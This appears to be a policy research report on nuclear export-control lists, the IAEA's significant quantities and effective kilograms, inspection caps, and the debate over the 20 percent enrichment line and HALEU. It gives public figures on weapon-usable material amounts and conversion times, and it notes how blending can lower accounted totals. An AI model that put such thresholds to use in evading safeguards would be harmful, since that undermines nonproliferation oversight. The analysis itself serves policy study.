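The Zangger Committee responded to new technology by adding detail to its clarifications. By 1990 it had done so four times:

- In November 1977 it brought the clarifications into line with the NSG's list.
- In February 1984 the IAEA published new detail on gas centrifuges.
- In August 1985 it published further items for reprocessing plants.
- In February 1990 it published items for gaseous diffusion, an older enrichment method that pushes the gas through porous barriers.

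Some governments thought the phrase had limits. When the first round added heavy water production plants, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that these lay outside Article III.2 and that listing them would therefore amount to changing the treaty. Their difficulty was presumably that heavy water is not itself fissionable material. All three agreed to control the plants anyway, but on the basis of their NSG commitments.

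In November 1990 the IAEA published the four rounds as one document, INFCIRC/209/Rev.1. The single example of "gas centrifuge assemblies" had become thirteen entries for rotating parts, stationary parts and supporting equipment, and reprocessing had gone from two items to six. The NSG updated its own list to match the Zangger Committee's in 1992, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*.

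Frequency changers now had an entry, which must date from 1984 because the 1990 text consolidated the earlier rounds without changing their substance. That was eight years after British officials learnt of Pakistan's first order. The entry sets four measurable conditions, including the same 600 to 2,000 hertz range that Britain had adopted in 1978. Unlike the British rule, it keeps the words "especially designed or prepared", so an officer has to consider what the equipment was made for as well as whether it meets the conditions.

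The 1990 list covers the valves less clearly. Its entry for special valves is in the section on gaseous diffusion plants. The section on centrifuge plants, the kind Pakistan was building, has no such entry. An officer reviewing an order like VAT's could argue that the valves belonged to the listed piping or feed systems. Otherwise the officer would have to rely on the word "include", which keeps the list open to items it does not name.

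### What a longer list costs

Detailed entries help a government whose law depends on the list, as Switzerland's did. They also help exporters, who can check a product against the list before spending money on a contract. Emerson might have turned down the 1978 order if its inverters had been on a public list.

Buyers can also read the list and use it to avoid the controls. If complete assemblies require safeguards, a purchasing agent can order parts, and if the parts are listed too, the agent can order the machines and materials to make them. Iraq did something close to this. The NSG's 2026 account describes, without naming the country, an NPT member that acquired unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build trigger-list items. Numerical conditions can also create gaps, since an entry that requires "all of the following characteristics" may not cover equipment that lacks one of them.

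The usual compromise is a detailed list that governments treat as a set of examples. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, describes the lists in its regulations as "illustrative" in a rule, NRC (2014). Treating the lists as examples stops buyers from arguing that anything unlisted is free to export, but honest exporters lose some of the certainty that a detailed list provides. This approach works only where national law lets officials control items that are not on the list.

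### Can a dual-use item be EDP?

Inverters began as a "grey area" problem and ended up on an EDP list. France later made two suggestions, and a British file, *Pages 216-222 from FCO 177-101*, assesses how the Zangger Committee was likely to receive them. One was to expand the NSG's trigger list. The writer pointed out that the committee's mandate was to determine what was EDP, and was unsure whether the items in France's table were dual-use. The other concerned the scope of IAEA safeguards, and the writer wanted to know what France intended.

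According to the same file, when trigger-list equipment went to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, exporters and the IAEA generally put it on the inventory of a safeguards agreement. The IAEA could then apply safeguards to the equipment itself, much as it does to nuclear material. That makes sense for a machine that chops up spent fuel, but doing the same for an inverter in a textile mill would send nuclear inspectors into an ordinary factory, probably for no benefit.

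The NSG now says that "dual-use items cannot be defined as EDP equipment", so it lists them separately. This rule settles which list a category of goods belongs on, but an officer can't use it to classify a particular inverter. An inverter built for centrifuges is EDP, while a standard model with the same output is dual-use, even though a centrifuge plant might run equally well on either. If a company slightly adapts its standard model for an enrichment plant, the classification again depends on what "prepared" means.

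### Durability and uneven application

The best argument for a purpose-based phrase is that it doesn't go out of date. The committee had revised its clarifications four times by 1990, while the words of Article III.2 stayed the same. The phrase can also cover technology that nobody has described in detail. The 1990 list has headings for the separation units used in two enrichment methods, the jet nozzle and the vortex, but no technical description of them, so a government that received an order for such equipment would have little except the phrase to guide its decision.

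The case against the test is that governments apply it differently, and a buyer needs only one willing seller. The United States described CORA's equipment in almost the same words as the treaty while Swiss companies went on supplying the plant. The test's vagueness made inaction easier to defend. Even after Britain had banned its own inverter sales, the United States had to approach West Germany several times to persuade it to halt exports that included inverters. A better definition would not have solved everything, because Japan's difficulty with inverters was a lack of legal power, and West Germany's reluctance had much to do with protecting its exports.

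## The IAEA's significant quantities of plutonium and uranium

Exporting governments had to judge what an inverter or a valve was for, and they often disagreed. The IAEA instead set numerical quantities for nuclear material, which inspectors can apply using scales and a laboratory. A group of experts made most of the judgements needed to set those quantities in the 1970s, and inspectors have used the results ever since.

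For the IAEA, a significant quantity (SQ) is roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive. These are the current values:

| Material | One SQ | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | All the plutonium, if less than 80 percent is plutonium-238 |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | The uranium-233 |
| HEU (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg | Only the uranium-235 |
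| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) | Only the uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 t | All the thorium |

Because only the uranium-235 counts, the total weight of one SQ of uranium depends on the enrichment. It is about 28 kilograms at 90 percent, 125 kilograms at exactly 20 percent, and nearly 1.9 tonnes at the 4 percent typical of reactor fuel. Roughly two spent fuel assemblies from a common type of power reactor contain one SQ of plutonium. Thorium is in the table because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233.

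A bomb can be made with less than one SQ, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, although people often call the SQ the minimum amount needed. A reader who takes the 8-kilogram SQ for plutonium as the minimum will think that 5 kilograms of missing plutonium are harmless. An SQ also differs from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction in given conditions. The IAEA's figures for plutonium and HEU are higher than that.

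Holding less than one SQ does not exempt material from safeguards. A separate rule limits exemptions for special fissionable material to one kilogram, an eighth of one SQ of plutonium.

### Where the numbers came from

The three figures for weapon-usable material go back to an October 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. The IAEA cites that report as the source for its "threshold amounts", the material needed for a single explosive device. These were 8 kilograms of nearly pure plutonium-239, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to more than 90 to 95 percent, and 8 kilograms of uranium-233.

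The IAEA kept the weights but applied them to a wider range of material. The 8-kilogram quantity now applies to almost any plutonium, including the mixture of isotopes in spent reactor fuel, and the 25-kilogram quantity applies to the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more.

The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA, had the job of putting numbers on "significant quantities". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and decided that four things needed numbers: the quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its estimates in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.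 In its account from the early 1980s, the IAEA still expected to replace them with better goals.

Critics later attacked two assumptions behind the quantities. The first is that some material is lost as scrap and residue while a state converts and shapes it, so the thresholds are larger than the amount that ends up in the weapon. According to Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, government spokesmen usually gave 5 to 6 kilograms of plutonium as the minimum for a simple first-generation weapon. By that figure, the IAEA's 8 kilograms included 2 to 3 kilograms for losses.

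The other assumption is that the builder has no experience making nuclear weapons. Thomas Shea, an IAEA official, wrote in 1992 that the SQs relate to a first nuclear explosive made by a state without nuclear weapons. The IAEA acknowledged that the nuclear-weapon states had sophisticated techniques that needed significantly less material, but treated these as special cases it did not have to consider.

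The IAEA observed that a single SQ would have hardly any political or military meaning in a country that already has an arsenal. Diplomats have long discussed a treaty that would end the production of fissile material for weapons and bring such countries under inspection. UNIDIR's *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023) says the treaty's negotiators would have to settle, among other things, what counts as a "significant quantity", because some parties would hold large stocks outside safeguards.

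### From a quantity to an inspection schedule

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, which was too vague for an inspector to work with. *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) explains that the IAEA narrowed this aim to being able to detect, in time, the diversion of one significant quantity (SQ) from a single facility. For each type of facility, the staff worked out the plausible ways to remove at least one SQ and hide the loss, then drew up inspections that would detect it. These became the Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995.

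The inspection goal for each facility has two parts, quantity and timeliness. To meet the quantity part, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody has removed one significant quantity (SQ) or more over an accounting period, usually about a year. The timeliness part covers a sudden removal, which a yearly stocktake might reveal too late.

Planning safeguards for one facility at a time leaves a gap, because a state could take less than one SQ from each of several plants. The IAEA recognised this in the early 1980s but thought the scheme would be unattractive to a state, since it would involve many installations and their staff. Guarding against it fully would have required inspections as intrusive as a government's own security system, and the IAEA did not think states would accept that.

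For the timeliness part, the IAEA starts from the conversion time. This is how long a state would need to turn stolen material into metal weapon components, if it had everything else ready. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, which Cochran quotes, it then set a goal for each kind of material:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
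| The same materials as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The first row looks like a mistake, because if a state needs at most ten days, an inspector who finds the loss after a month is three weeks late. Cochran called the difference between the two times "puzzling".

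Part of the explanation is in SAGSI's advice. It recommended a detection time of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, and the IAEA took this to mean between one and three times as long. Three times ten days is a month, so the goal only just fits. (In the early 1980s the IAEA aimed for two to three weeks.)

The way plants operate also limits how often a full inventory can be taken. To measure everything in a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, the operator has to stop production, clean out the equipment and, ideally, convert the contents into a form that can be measured accurately. That often takes longer than seven to ten days, so a plant that took a full inventory every ten days would have little or no time for production. The IAEA thought four shutdowns a year was the practical maximum, and most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two. Between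 shutdowns, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and partial stocktakes, and at some larger plants they are present continuously.

The IAEA also thought a state was less likely to steal material suddenly than slowly. The state would know that the next inventory would expose a sudden theft, and it could instead legally leave the NPT with three months' notice.

Cochran accepted the estimate of seven to ten days, partly because American workers had made the last uranium components for a wartime bomb about that fast in 1945. But he objected that both figures were too short to be useful. Even if inspectors raised the alarm after a week, there would not be time for IAEA staff to write their report and get it through the board to the Security Council, let alone for diplomats to apply pressure. He concluded that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold an SQ of separated plutonium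 or HEU at all. If he is right, no inspection schedule will solve the problem, and the choice of SQ matters less than who may have the material.

### The 1994 dispute

In the summer of 1994, German authorities seized nuclear material that smugglers had apparently brought out of Russia. The amounts looked small when newspapers compared them with the 6 to 10 kilograms of plutonium they said a bomb required.

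On 18 August, Cochran and his NRDC colleague Christopher Paine wrote to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, asking for an eightfold cut in the SQs for weapon-usable material, to 1 kilogram for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kilograms for the uranium-235 in HEU. They published their case four days later. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) is a revised version that reprints the letters and the press coverage.

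They mainly argued that a capable state could build a weapon with much less material than the IAEA's figures, using knowledge that American designers had by around 1950 and that later became public. They objected to the IAEA assuming a beginner, because safeguards applied equally to countries with skilled engineers, such as Japan and Germany. They also called the allowance for waste imprudent, since a state could recover much of it. And because a state could take material from several places, they thought the SQ should be well below the amount needed for one weapon.

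Reactions from weapons experts were mixed. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted the plutonium figure lowered "at least to four kilograms and perhaps somewhat less". William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory thought a lower number probably made sense if it was economically feasible, but he cared more about having the debate than about the exact figure. Ted Taylor, a former bomb designer, praised the NRDC for performing a public service.

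Carson Mark, who had led weapons design work at Los Alamos for two decades, strongly disagreed. He accepted that sophisticated designers could manage with less material but was not sure that terrorists could, and he called announcing a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake".

Mark's objection is about theft, whereas the IAEA uses the SQ in inspecting states. The agency leaves protection against theft to governments, which often use smaller figures. In the United States, for instance, the strictest rules for licensed companies began at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. But Cochran and Paine had encouraged confusion between the two threats by using the smuggling cases to promote their proposal.

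The nuclear industry objected to the cost. Marilyn Meigs, of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, said companies would have to refit all their facilities to measure smaller quantities, which "would drive the economics haywire". She also said no one had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site, and accused the NRDC of a hidden agenda to end reprocessing. Cochran said openly that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce, which is evidence of his motives but doesn't affect whether his numbers were right.

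In response, the IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." The IAEA was then spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities, and Kyd thought the cost could easily double if inspectors had to account for smaller losses.

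Bruno Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards, replied formally on 13 September. He confirmed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. He wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly, considering the mass and isotopes of the material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had each time found too little justification for a change. He also disputed the idea that inspectors would miss anything below 8 kilograms, describing detection as "a continuum" with some probability of noticing a diversion of any size.

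### What a lower figure would demand

Cochran and Paine illustrated their case with a simplified plant that makes reactor fuel from about 700 kilograms of plutonium a year. Each year, 15 kilograms fewer leave than enter. The operator says the missing plutonium is stuck inside the equipment and measures it from outside, with an error of about 10 percent. The uncertainty grows with the amount stuck:

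$$\text{uncertainty after } t \text{ years} = 0.10 \times 15\ \text{kg} \times t = 1.5t\ \text{kg}$$

With a significant quantity (SQ) of 8 kilograms, the IAEA would become seriously concerned that measurement error could hide a diversion only after five years, when the error reaches 7.5 kilograms. With an SQ of 4 kilograms, it would become seriously concerned after about two years and eight months. With an SQ of 1 kilogram, this would happen after eight months, so the IAEA would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

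*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) describes almost exactly this problem at a plant in Tokai, Japan. The plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for. Most or all of it was probably powder stuck in the equipment, but the measurements were uncertain by about 15 percent, or about 10 kilograms, so the IAEA could not rule out the loss of one SQ. It wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which it handled the plutonium, but the operator refused until an American advocacy group made the discrepancy public in 1994. The clean-up and new equipment cost $100 million, more than the IAEA spent each year on inspections worldwide. By November 1996 the operator had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kilograms.

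If the SQ had been 1 kilogram, the dispute would have started much sooner. A 15 percent error in measuring the stuck plutonium would have reached 1 kilogram once just under 7 kilograms had built up, which probably happened in the plant's first year. Even after the cleanup, the plant might have failed the test without the better instruments the operator installed.

At stores, a lower SQ mainly means checking more items. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each containing 1 kilogram of plutonium, and inspectors can always recognise an emptied can when they open it. To steal 8 kilograms, a state has to empty eight cans. Inspectors who open 31 cans at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. To have the same chance of detecting a theft of 4 kilograms, they have to open 52 cans, and for 1 kilogram, 95. Kyd's guess that costs could double therefore looks plausible. So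 does Moore's estimate that halving the SQ for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, although inspectors could instead check more items at each inspection.

At the largest plants, inspectors could not meet even the existing goal by accounting alone. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the IAEA's own formula to the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho:

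$$E = 3.29 \times \sigma \times A$$

Here *E* is the smallest loss that accountants can expect to detect, *σ* is the relative measurement error, and *A* is the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. The factor 3.29 comes from requiring a 95 percent chance of detection and at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With an error of 1 percent and one inventory a year, Miller got 246 kilograms, more than 30 SQs. Monthly inventories would reduce this only to about 20 kilograms if the error stayed the same.

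For a time, the IAEA used this formula to set a looser target at such plants, but it left that target out of its 1991 criteria. Lyman remarks that dropping it could be a way of hiding how poor the accounting was.

Pellaud's continuum is statistically correct, but it is less reassuring for small losses. A plant's instruments might be just accurate enough to detect an 8-kilogram loss 95 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent. At the same alarm threshold, they would detect a 4-kilogram loss half the time and a 1-kilogram loss about 11 percent of the time, which is only about twice the false alarm rate.

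Whether such odds are good enough depends on what safeguards are for. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1995), in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, noted that measurement errors can make a shortfall look smaller or larger. If a plant's accounts are uncertain by 80 kilograms, a state that takes 80 can't know in advance whether the error will hide the theft or make the shortfall look like 160. Even a 10 percent chance of detection may be enough to deter it. But detection is also a goal under paragraph 28, and 10 percent is far below the 90 percent or more that the IAEA aimed for.

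### Which objections were technical

The two sides disagreed less about the amount of plutonium than their statements suggested. Kyd conceded that the IAEA's figure was too high, and Garwin wanted 4 kilograms or less. In February 1994 the US Department of Energy had already stated that 4 kilograms was hypothetically enough for one device. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that this did not directly imply an SQ of 4 kilograms, because the SQ includes an allowance for losses, but added that a state could recover much of the lost material.

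This evidence makes a strong technical case for a plutonium SQ below 8 kilograms. The case for 1 kilogram is weaker, because it depends on a very skilled designer, whereas the IAEA intended the SQ to cover a first device. Cochran and Paine are right, though, that one figure for every country has to cover the most capable ones too. The experts said much less about uranium, and the Department of Energy had issued no similar statement for uranium-235.

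The arguments for keeping 8 kilograms were mostly about money. Meigs and Kyd said so directly, and Pellaud listed cost as one factor. Measurement error is partly a technical limit and partly a matter of cost. The Tokai operator bought better instruments once it had to, but at a plant as large as Rokkasho, no budget would have made the methods of the time accurate enough.

The IAEA could have lowered the SQ from 8 kilograms to, say, 4 despite the cost of inspections. It already accepted goals of up to five SQs at a few plants, and it could have allowed larger multiples at the plants that needed them. The published figure would then have been closer to the amount needed for a weapon, but the IAEA would have had to admit that inspectors fell short of it in more places. Member states presumably didn't want to pay for the extra inspections or publicize the shortfall.

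### Later criticism and the state as a whole

Pellaud had written that the IAEA was studying its numbers as part of a larger reform and would send proposals to its board in 1995. The reform, known as Programme 93+2, responded mainly to Iraq, where inspectors who concentrated on declared sites had missed a secret weapons programme. It left the SQs unchanged, but it led to new inspection rights and, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, to a profound change in how the IAEA evaluates information about a state.

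In 2005 Cochran again called the values "technically erroneous and excessive", and Lyman thought the detection probabilities from the 1970s were too low after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when people had accepted more false alarms at airports in return for better security. SAGSI had meanwhile reviewed the Safeguards Criteria and found them "basically sound", according to the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2004. It gave priority to wider use of "integrated safeguards", which allow lighter inspection in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

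There was also pressure to relax some standards. An Australian government paper, *The Categorisation of Nuclear Material in the Context of Integrated Safeguards*, argued for flexibility to apply less rigorous standards to lower-risk material. Lyman feared that the IAEA would neglect basic accounting at declared plants, where a state or a group of insiders could still remove enough plutonium for a few weapons.

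The 1977 figures were still in use in December 2025, when Moore wrote that changing them would be politically charged because the IAEA is chronically short of money. He said the system arguably has a gap if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without detection, and that governments should acknowledge the gap and keep reassessing the risk.

The IAEA has changed how it uses the figures. The Safeguards Criteria set the same inspections for every facility of a given type, on the assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Since 2004 the IAEA has gradually moved to a "state-level" approach, in which it considers a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Its staff map the technically plausible routes by which that country could acquire one SQ of weapon-usable metal, including routes through secret plants. They then choose inspections to cover each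 step, taking account of six factors, including the country's technical capabilities and its cooperation with inspectors.

A typical inspection target is a stated probability of detecting the diversion of one SQ within a stated period. IAEA staff can vary the probability and the period by country, so two countries with identical stores of plutonium may have different inspection schedules, even though the SQ is 8 kilograms for both.

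## The effective kilogram and the 20 percent enrichment line

Significant quantities (SQs) guide what inspectors look for, but safeguards agreements use an older unit, the effective kilogram, for most routine matters, such as how many days a year inspectors may spend in a plant and which holdings are too small to be worth checking.

A country might have tonnes of natural uranium, some reactor fuel and a little plutonium. The sum of their plain weights would mean very little, so the IAEA multiplies each weight by a factor first. The factors date from its 1965 rules, which it reissued with additions as *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968):

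| Material | Effective kilograms |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | Weight in kilograms |
| Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more | Weight × enrichment squared |
| Uranium between 0.5 and 1 percent, including natural uranium | Weight × 0.0001 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5 percent or less, and thorium | Weight × 0.00005 |

Enrichment goes into the formula as a fraction, so 4 percent is 0.04. One tonne of reactor fuel at 4 percent is 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. One kilogram of uranium at 90 percent is 0.81 effective kilograms. INFCIRC/153, the NPT model agreement, uses the same definition.

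### Where the squaring came from

The IAEA was already squaring the enrichment in its first safeguards rules, *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961). Safeguards did not apply to material it supplied if the country had no more than 200 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 or fully enriched uranium in peaceful use. An appendix gave the equivalent for weaker uranium:

$$\text{uranium in kilograms} = \frac{0.2}{\text{enrichment}^2}$$

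At 20 percent enrichment, this comes to 5 kilograms.

Neither the 1961 rules nor the 1965 rules give a reason for squaring the enrichment. Multiplying the weight by the enrichment once gives the amount of uranium-235. Multiplying by it again can be read as a discount for dilution, since dilute uranium needs more work before it can be used in a weapon. But a cube would also discount for dilution, so this doesn't explain why the drafters chose a square. They may have wanted a formula that was easy to use.

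The two small factors seem to have been chosen to match earlier exemption limits. The 1961 rules exempted up to 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. With the 1965 factors, each of these amounts equals one effective kilogram. The same tonnages are now the SQs for these materials. The factor of 0.0001 is also 1 percent squared, which avoids a jump at 1 percent enrichment. Squaring the enrichment of natural uranium, about 0.7 percent, would give a factor about half as large.

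Effective kilograms weight uranium by the square of its enrichment, so blending it with less enriched uranium lowers the total. Ten kilograms of uranium at 90 percent is 8.1 effective kilograms. Diluting it to 20 percent with natural uranium produces about 46 kilograms of material but only 1.9 effective kilograms. A state could therefore reduce its total on paper without getting rid of any uranium-235. In 1968 the IAEA addressed this for plants that mix safeguarded and unsafeguarded uranium. If the blend has fewer effective kilograms than the safeguarded uranium that went into it, the whole blend stays under safeguards.

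### What the unit decides

One effective kilogram is the point at which a state must give notice of an export, and it also helps to distinguish a "facility" from a minor location. The United States has put this threshold into its own regulations, where the NRC's *§ 75.4 Definitions* classes any site licensed for more than one effective kilogram as a facility for IAEA purposes.

The next line is at five effective kilograms. Paragraph 79 of INFCIRC/153 looks at what a facility contains or what passes through it in a year, whichever is greater. Up to five effective kilograms, the IAEA may make one routine inspection a year. Above that, paragraph 80 caps the number of days that inspectors can spend there, where *E* is the amount in effective kilograms and one inspector on site for up to eight hours counts as a day:

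- Reactors and sealed stores: 50 days a year.
- Other plants with plutonium, or with uranium enriched to more than 5 percent: 30 × √*E* days, with the cap never set below 450.
- All other plants: 100 + 0.4 × *E* days.

(The text gives some of these in "man-years" of 300 days.)

These formulas set the maximum amount of inspection, and the IAEA may do less. For large reactors, they were a big concession. The 1965 rules allowed one more inspection a year for roughly every five effective kilograms, up to twelve inspections, and access "at all times" above 60 effective kilograms. A power reactor with 80 tonnes of 4 percent fuel has 128 effective kilograms, so those rules would have let inspectors in at any time. INFCIRC/153 limits them to 50 days. States joining the NPT were opening all their peaceful nuclear material to inspection, and presumably they wanted a limit in return.

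The IAEA's original aim was even stricter. In 1961 it wanted to visit reactors below 100 megawatts, which are small for power stations, often enough to keep the measurement error between visits within 0.2 kilograms of plutonium or the equivalent. The 8-kilogram SQ that inspectors later adopted for plutonium is 40 times as large.

### One fuel factory at five enrichments

Suppose a factory makes fuel from 10 tonnes of uranium a year and never has more than that on site. Its obligations depend on the enrichment:

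| Enrichment | Effective kilograms | Maximum inspector-days a year | SQs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16 | 106 | 5.3 |
| 5% | 25 | 110 | 6.7 |
| 6% | 36 | 450 | 8 |
| 19.75% | 390 | 593 | 26 |
| 20% | 400 | 600 | 80 |

At 4 percent, the factory has 10,000 × 0.04² = 16 effective kilograms, which is above five, so the caps apply. The formula for "all other plants" gives 100 + 0.4 × 16 = 106 days. At 6 percent, the square-root formula gives only 180 days, so the minimum of 450 days applies.

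The number of effective kilograms rises smoothly with enrichment, but the drafters made the cap on inspections roughly quadruple at 5 percent. They probably chose 5 percent because ordinary power reactor fuel is below it. At 20 percent, where the number of significant quantities (SQs) triples, the cap hardly changes.

The one-kilogram exemption limit in paragraph 37 shows how to draw a line at 20 percent enrichment without a jump in the amount counted. Plutonium counts towards the limit by weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment, which is the weight of its uranium-235. Below 20 percent, it counts as its weight times five times the square of its enrichment. The two formulas agree at 20 percent, since 5 × 0.2² is 0.2.

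The factor of five looks arbitrary, but it reproduces the 1961 limit. Below 20 percent, both rules let a state keep the same amount outside safeguards, for example 125 kilograms at 4 percent. The difference is all at the top. For uranium at 90 percent the limit went up from about 250 grams to 1.1 kilograms, and for plutonium from 200 grams to one kilogram. So the IAEA relaxed its exemption for the most sensitive materials and left it unchanged for the rest. (In practice the change was smaller than it sounds, because the 1961 rules provided for no routine inspections below one kilogram anyway.)

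### Two units that disagree

One tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent is 39 effective kilograms and 2.6 significant quantities (SQs). One tonne at 20 percent contains only 2.5 kilograms more uranium-235, an increase of about 1 percent, but it is 40 effective kilograms and 8 SQs.

The two units also rank materials differently:

| Material | Weight of one SQ | One SQ in effective kilograms | Weight of five effective kilograms |
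|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 | 5 kg |
| Uranium at 90% | 28 kg | 22.5 | 6.2 kg |
| Uranium at 20% | 125 kg | 5 | 125 kg |
| Uranium at 19.75% | 380 kg | 14.8 | 128 kg |
| Uranium at 4% | 1.9 t | 3 | 3.1 t |
| Natural uranium | 10 t | 1 | 50 t |
| Thorium | 20 t | 1 | 100 t |

A site could hold 50 tonnes of natural uranium, or five SQs, and still be subject to no more than one routine inspection a year. For plutonium, the same limit is 5 kilograms, well below one SQ.

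The two units serve different purposes, so this is not a contradiction. The effective kilogram is used to decide how much inspection a state has agreed to accept. It has to cover every material, but its weights can be rough because five effective kilograms is not meant to represent a bomb's worth of anything. An SQ is supposed to correspond to roughly the amount of material needed for one explosive device. An AI treaty that added up different kinds of chips would also need weights, and its drafters would have to decide which of these two purposes the total was for.

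Measurement error matters less with a smooth weight. If an inspector measures the enrichment of that tonne as 19.9 percent when it is really 20, the effective kilograms are wrong by 1 percent, while the SQs are wrong by a factor of three. A step also gives a plant's owner a strong reason to stop just below it, as designers of new reactors do at 20 percent, whereas a smooth weight gives little reason to stop at any particular value.

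Steps do have a political advantage. If a country that has always enriched uranium to 4 percent starts enriching to 20, other governments can see that it has crossed a recognised line without having to agree on how worrying a gradual increase is. Any line serves this purpose if everyone accepts it. But the choice of line should still be defensible, and there are doubts about whether 20 percent is.

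### How 20 percent became the line

Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) give the fullest public account of the 20 percent line's origin in an article in *Science*. Two of the five who wrote it, Edwin Lyman and Richard Garwin, had already criticised the IAEA's significant quantities.

In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was deciding what research reactors the country could export. Using studies from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, it concluded that uranium enriched below 10 percent could not be used in a weapon in any quantity. Between 10 and 20 percent, a large enough quantity had "weapon significance". The AEC still allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, provided the quantity was too small to have weapon significance. It did so partly because it worried that reactors using less enriched fuel would cost more.

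The original rule therefore limited both enrichment and quantity. The quantity limit disappeared when the AEC, after another study in the mid-1960s, wrote domestic security rules that exempted *any* quantity below 20 percent. In 1979 its successor as regulator, the NRC, used 20 percent as the lower limit for weapons-usable uranium in its rule on physical protection.

The IAEA had no line at 20 percent enrichment in 1961, though its worked examples included research reactors with fuel enriched to 20 percent. The exemption formula included the line by 1965, and it later became the boundary between the two significant quantities for enriched uranium. The IAEA presumably followed American export practice in choosing 20 percent.

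It is unclear why the AEC dropped the quantity limit, because the details are still classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggest some reasons. Research reactors were almost the only users of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. A single reactor held too little to matter, and regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several at once. The AEC's industry advisers also expected reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made this uranium a minor concern. If these explanations are right, the line was reasonable for the nuclear industry of the 1960s but depended on the material staying scarce.

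### The dispute over HALEU

Uranium enriched to just under 20 percent may not stay scarce. It is now called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, a range that starts at 5 percent in some definitions and 10 percent in others. Many designs for small and advanced reactors need HALEU, and most designers prefer 19.75 percent enrichment. Among the designs the US government was supporting in 2024, the cores held from several hundred to many thousands of kilograms.

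Kemp and colleagues argued that the practical enrichment limit for weapons is well below 20 percent and that a single reactor might contain enough HALEU for a weapon. They cited the old Los Alamos finding and Los Alamos veteran Carson Mark's 1984 testimony to Congress, in which he confirmed that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent was usable in weapons.

They recommended that weapons experts at the US laboratories review the risk again, and that an independent body check the review because the Department of Energy was spending heavily on HALEU and had a conflict of interest. They also recommended that fuel for power reactors stay below 10 to 12 percent enrichment, and that companies using more highly enriched fuel anyway guard larger quantities as "Category I" material, like plutonium and HEU. HALEU is at most Category II, where security is meant to detect a theft early rather than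 prevent it, as Category I requires.

The industry's main reply came from the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members. It said that research reactors had used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that turning reactor fuel into a weapon was highly complex, and impossible for some types of fuel. It argued that any change to the 20 percent line should come through the IAEA, not from the United States alone. It also objected that the call for a review had already stated what the review should conclude.

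The safety record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the argument for a lower limit is that research reactors have too little HALEU to matter and power reactors will have much more. The society's point about the IAEA was stronger. If the United States alone adopted 10 percent, other suppliers could keep selling 19.75 percent fuel, and inspectors would still apply the old SQ to it. The society's claim that the international community had set the existing definitions by "carefully considering the real risks" is hard to reconcile with the AEC's reasoning in 1954, which was partly about the price of reactors.

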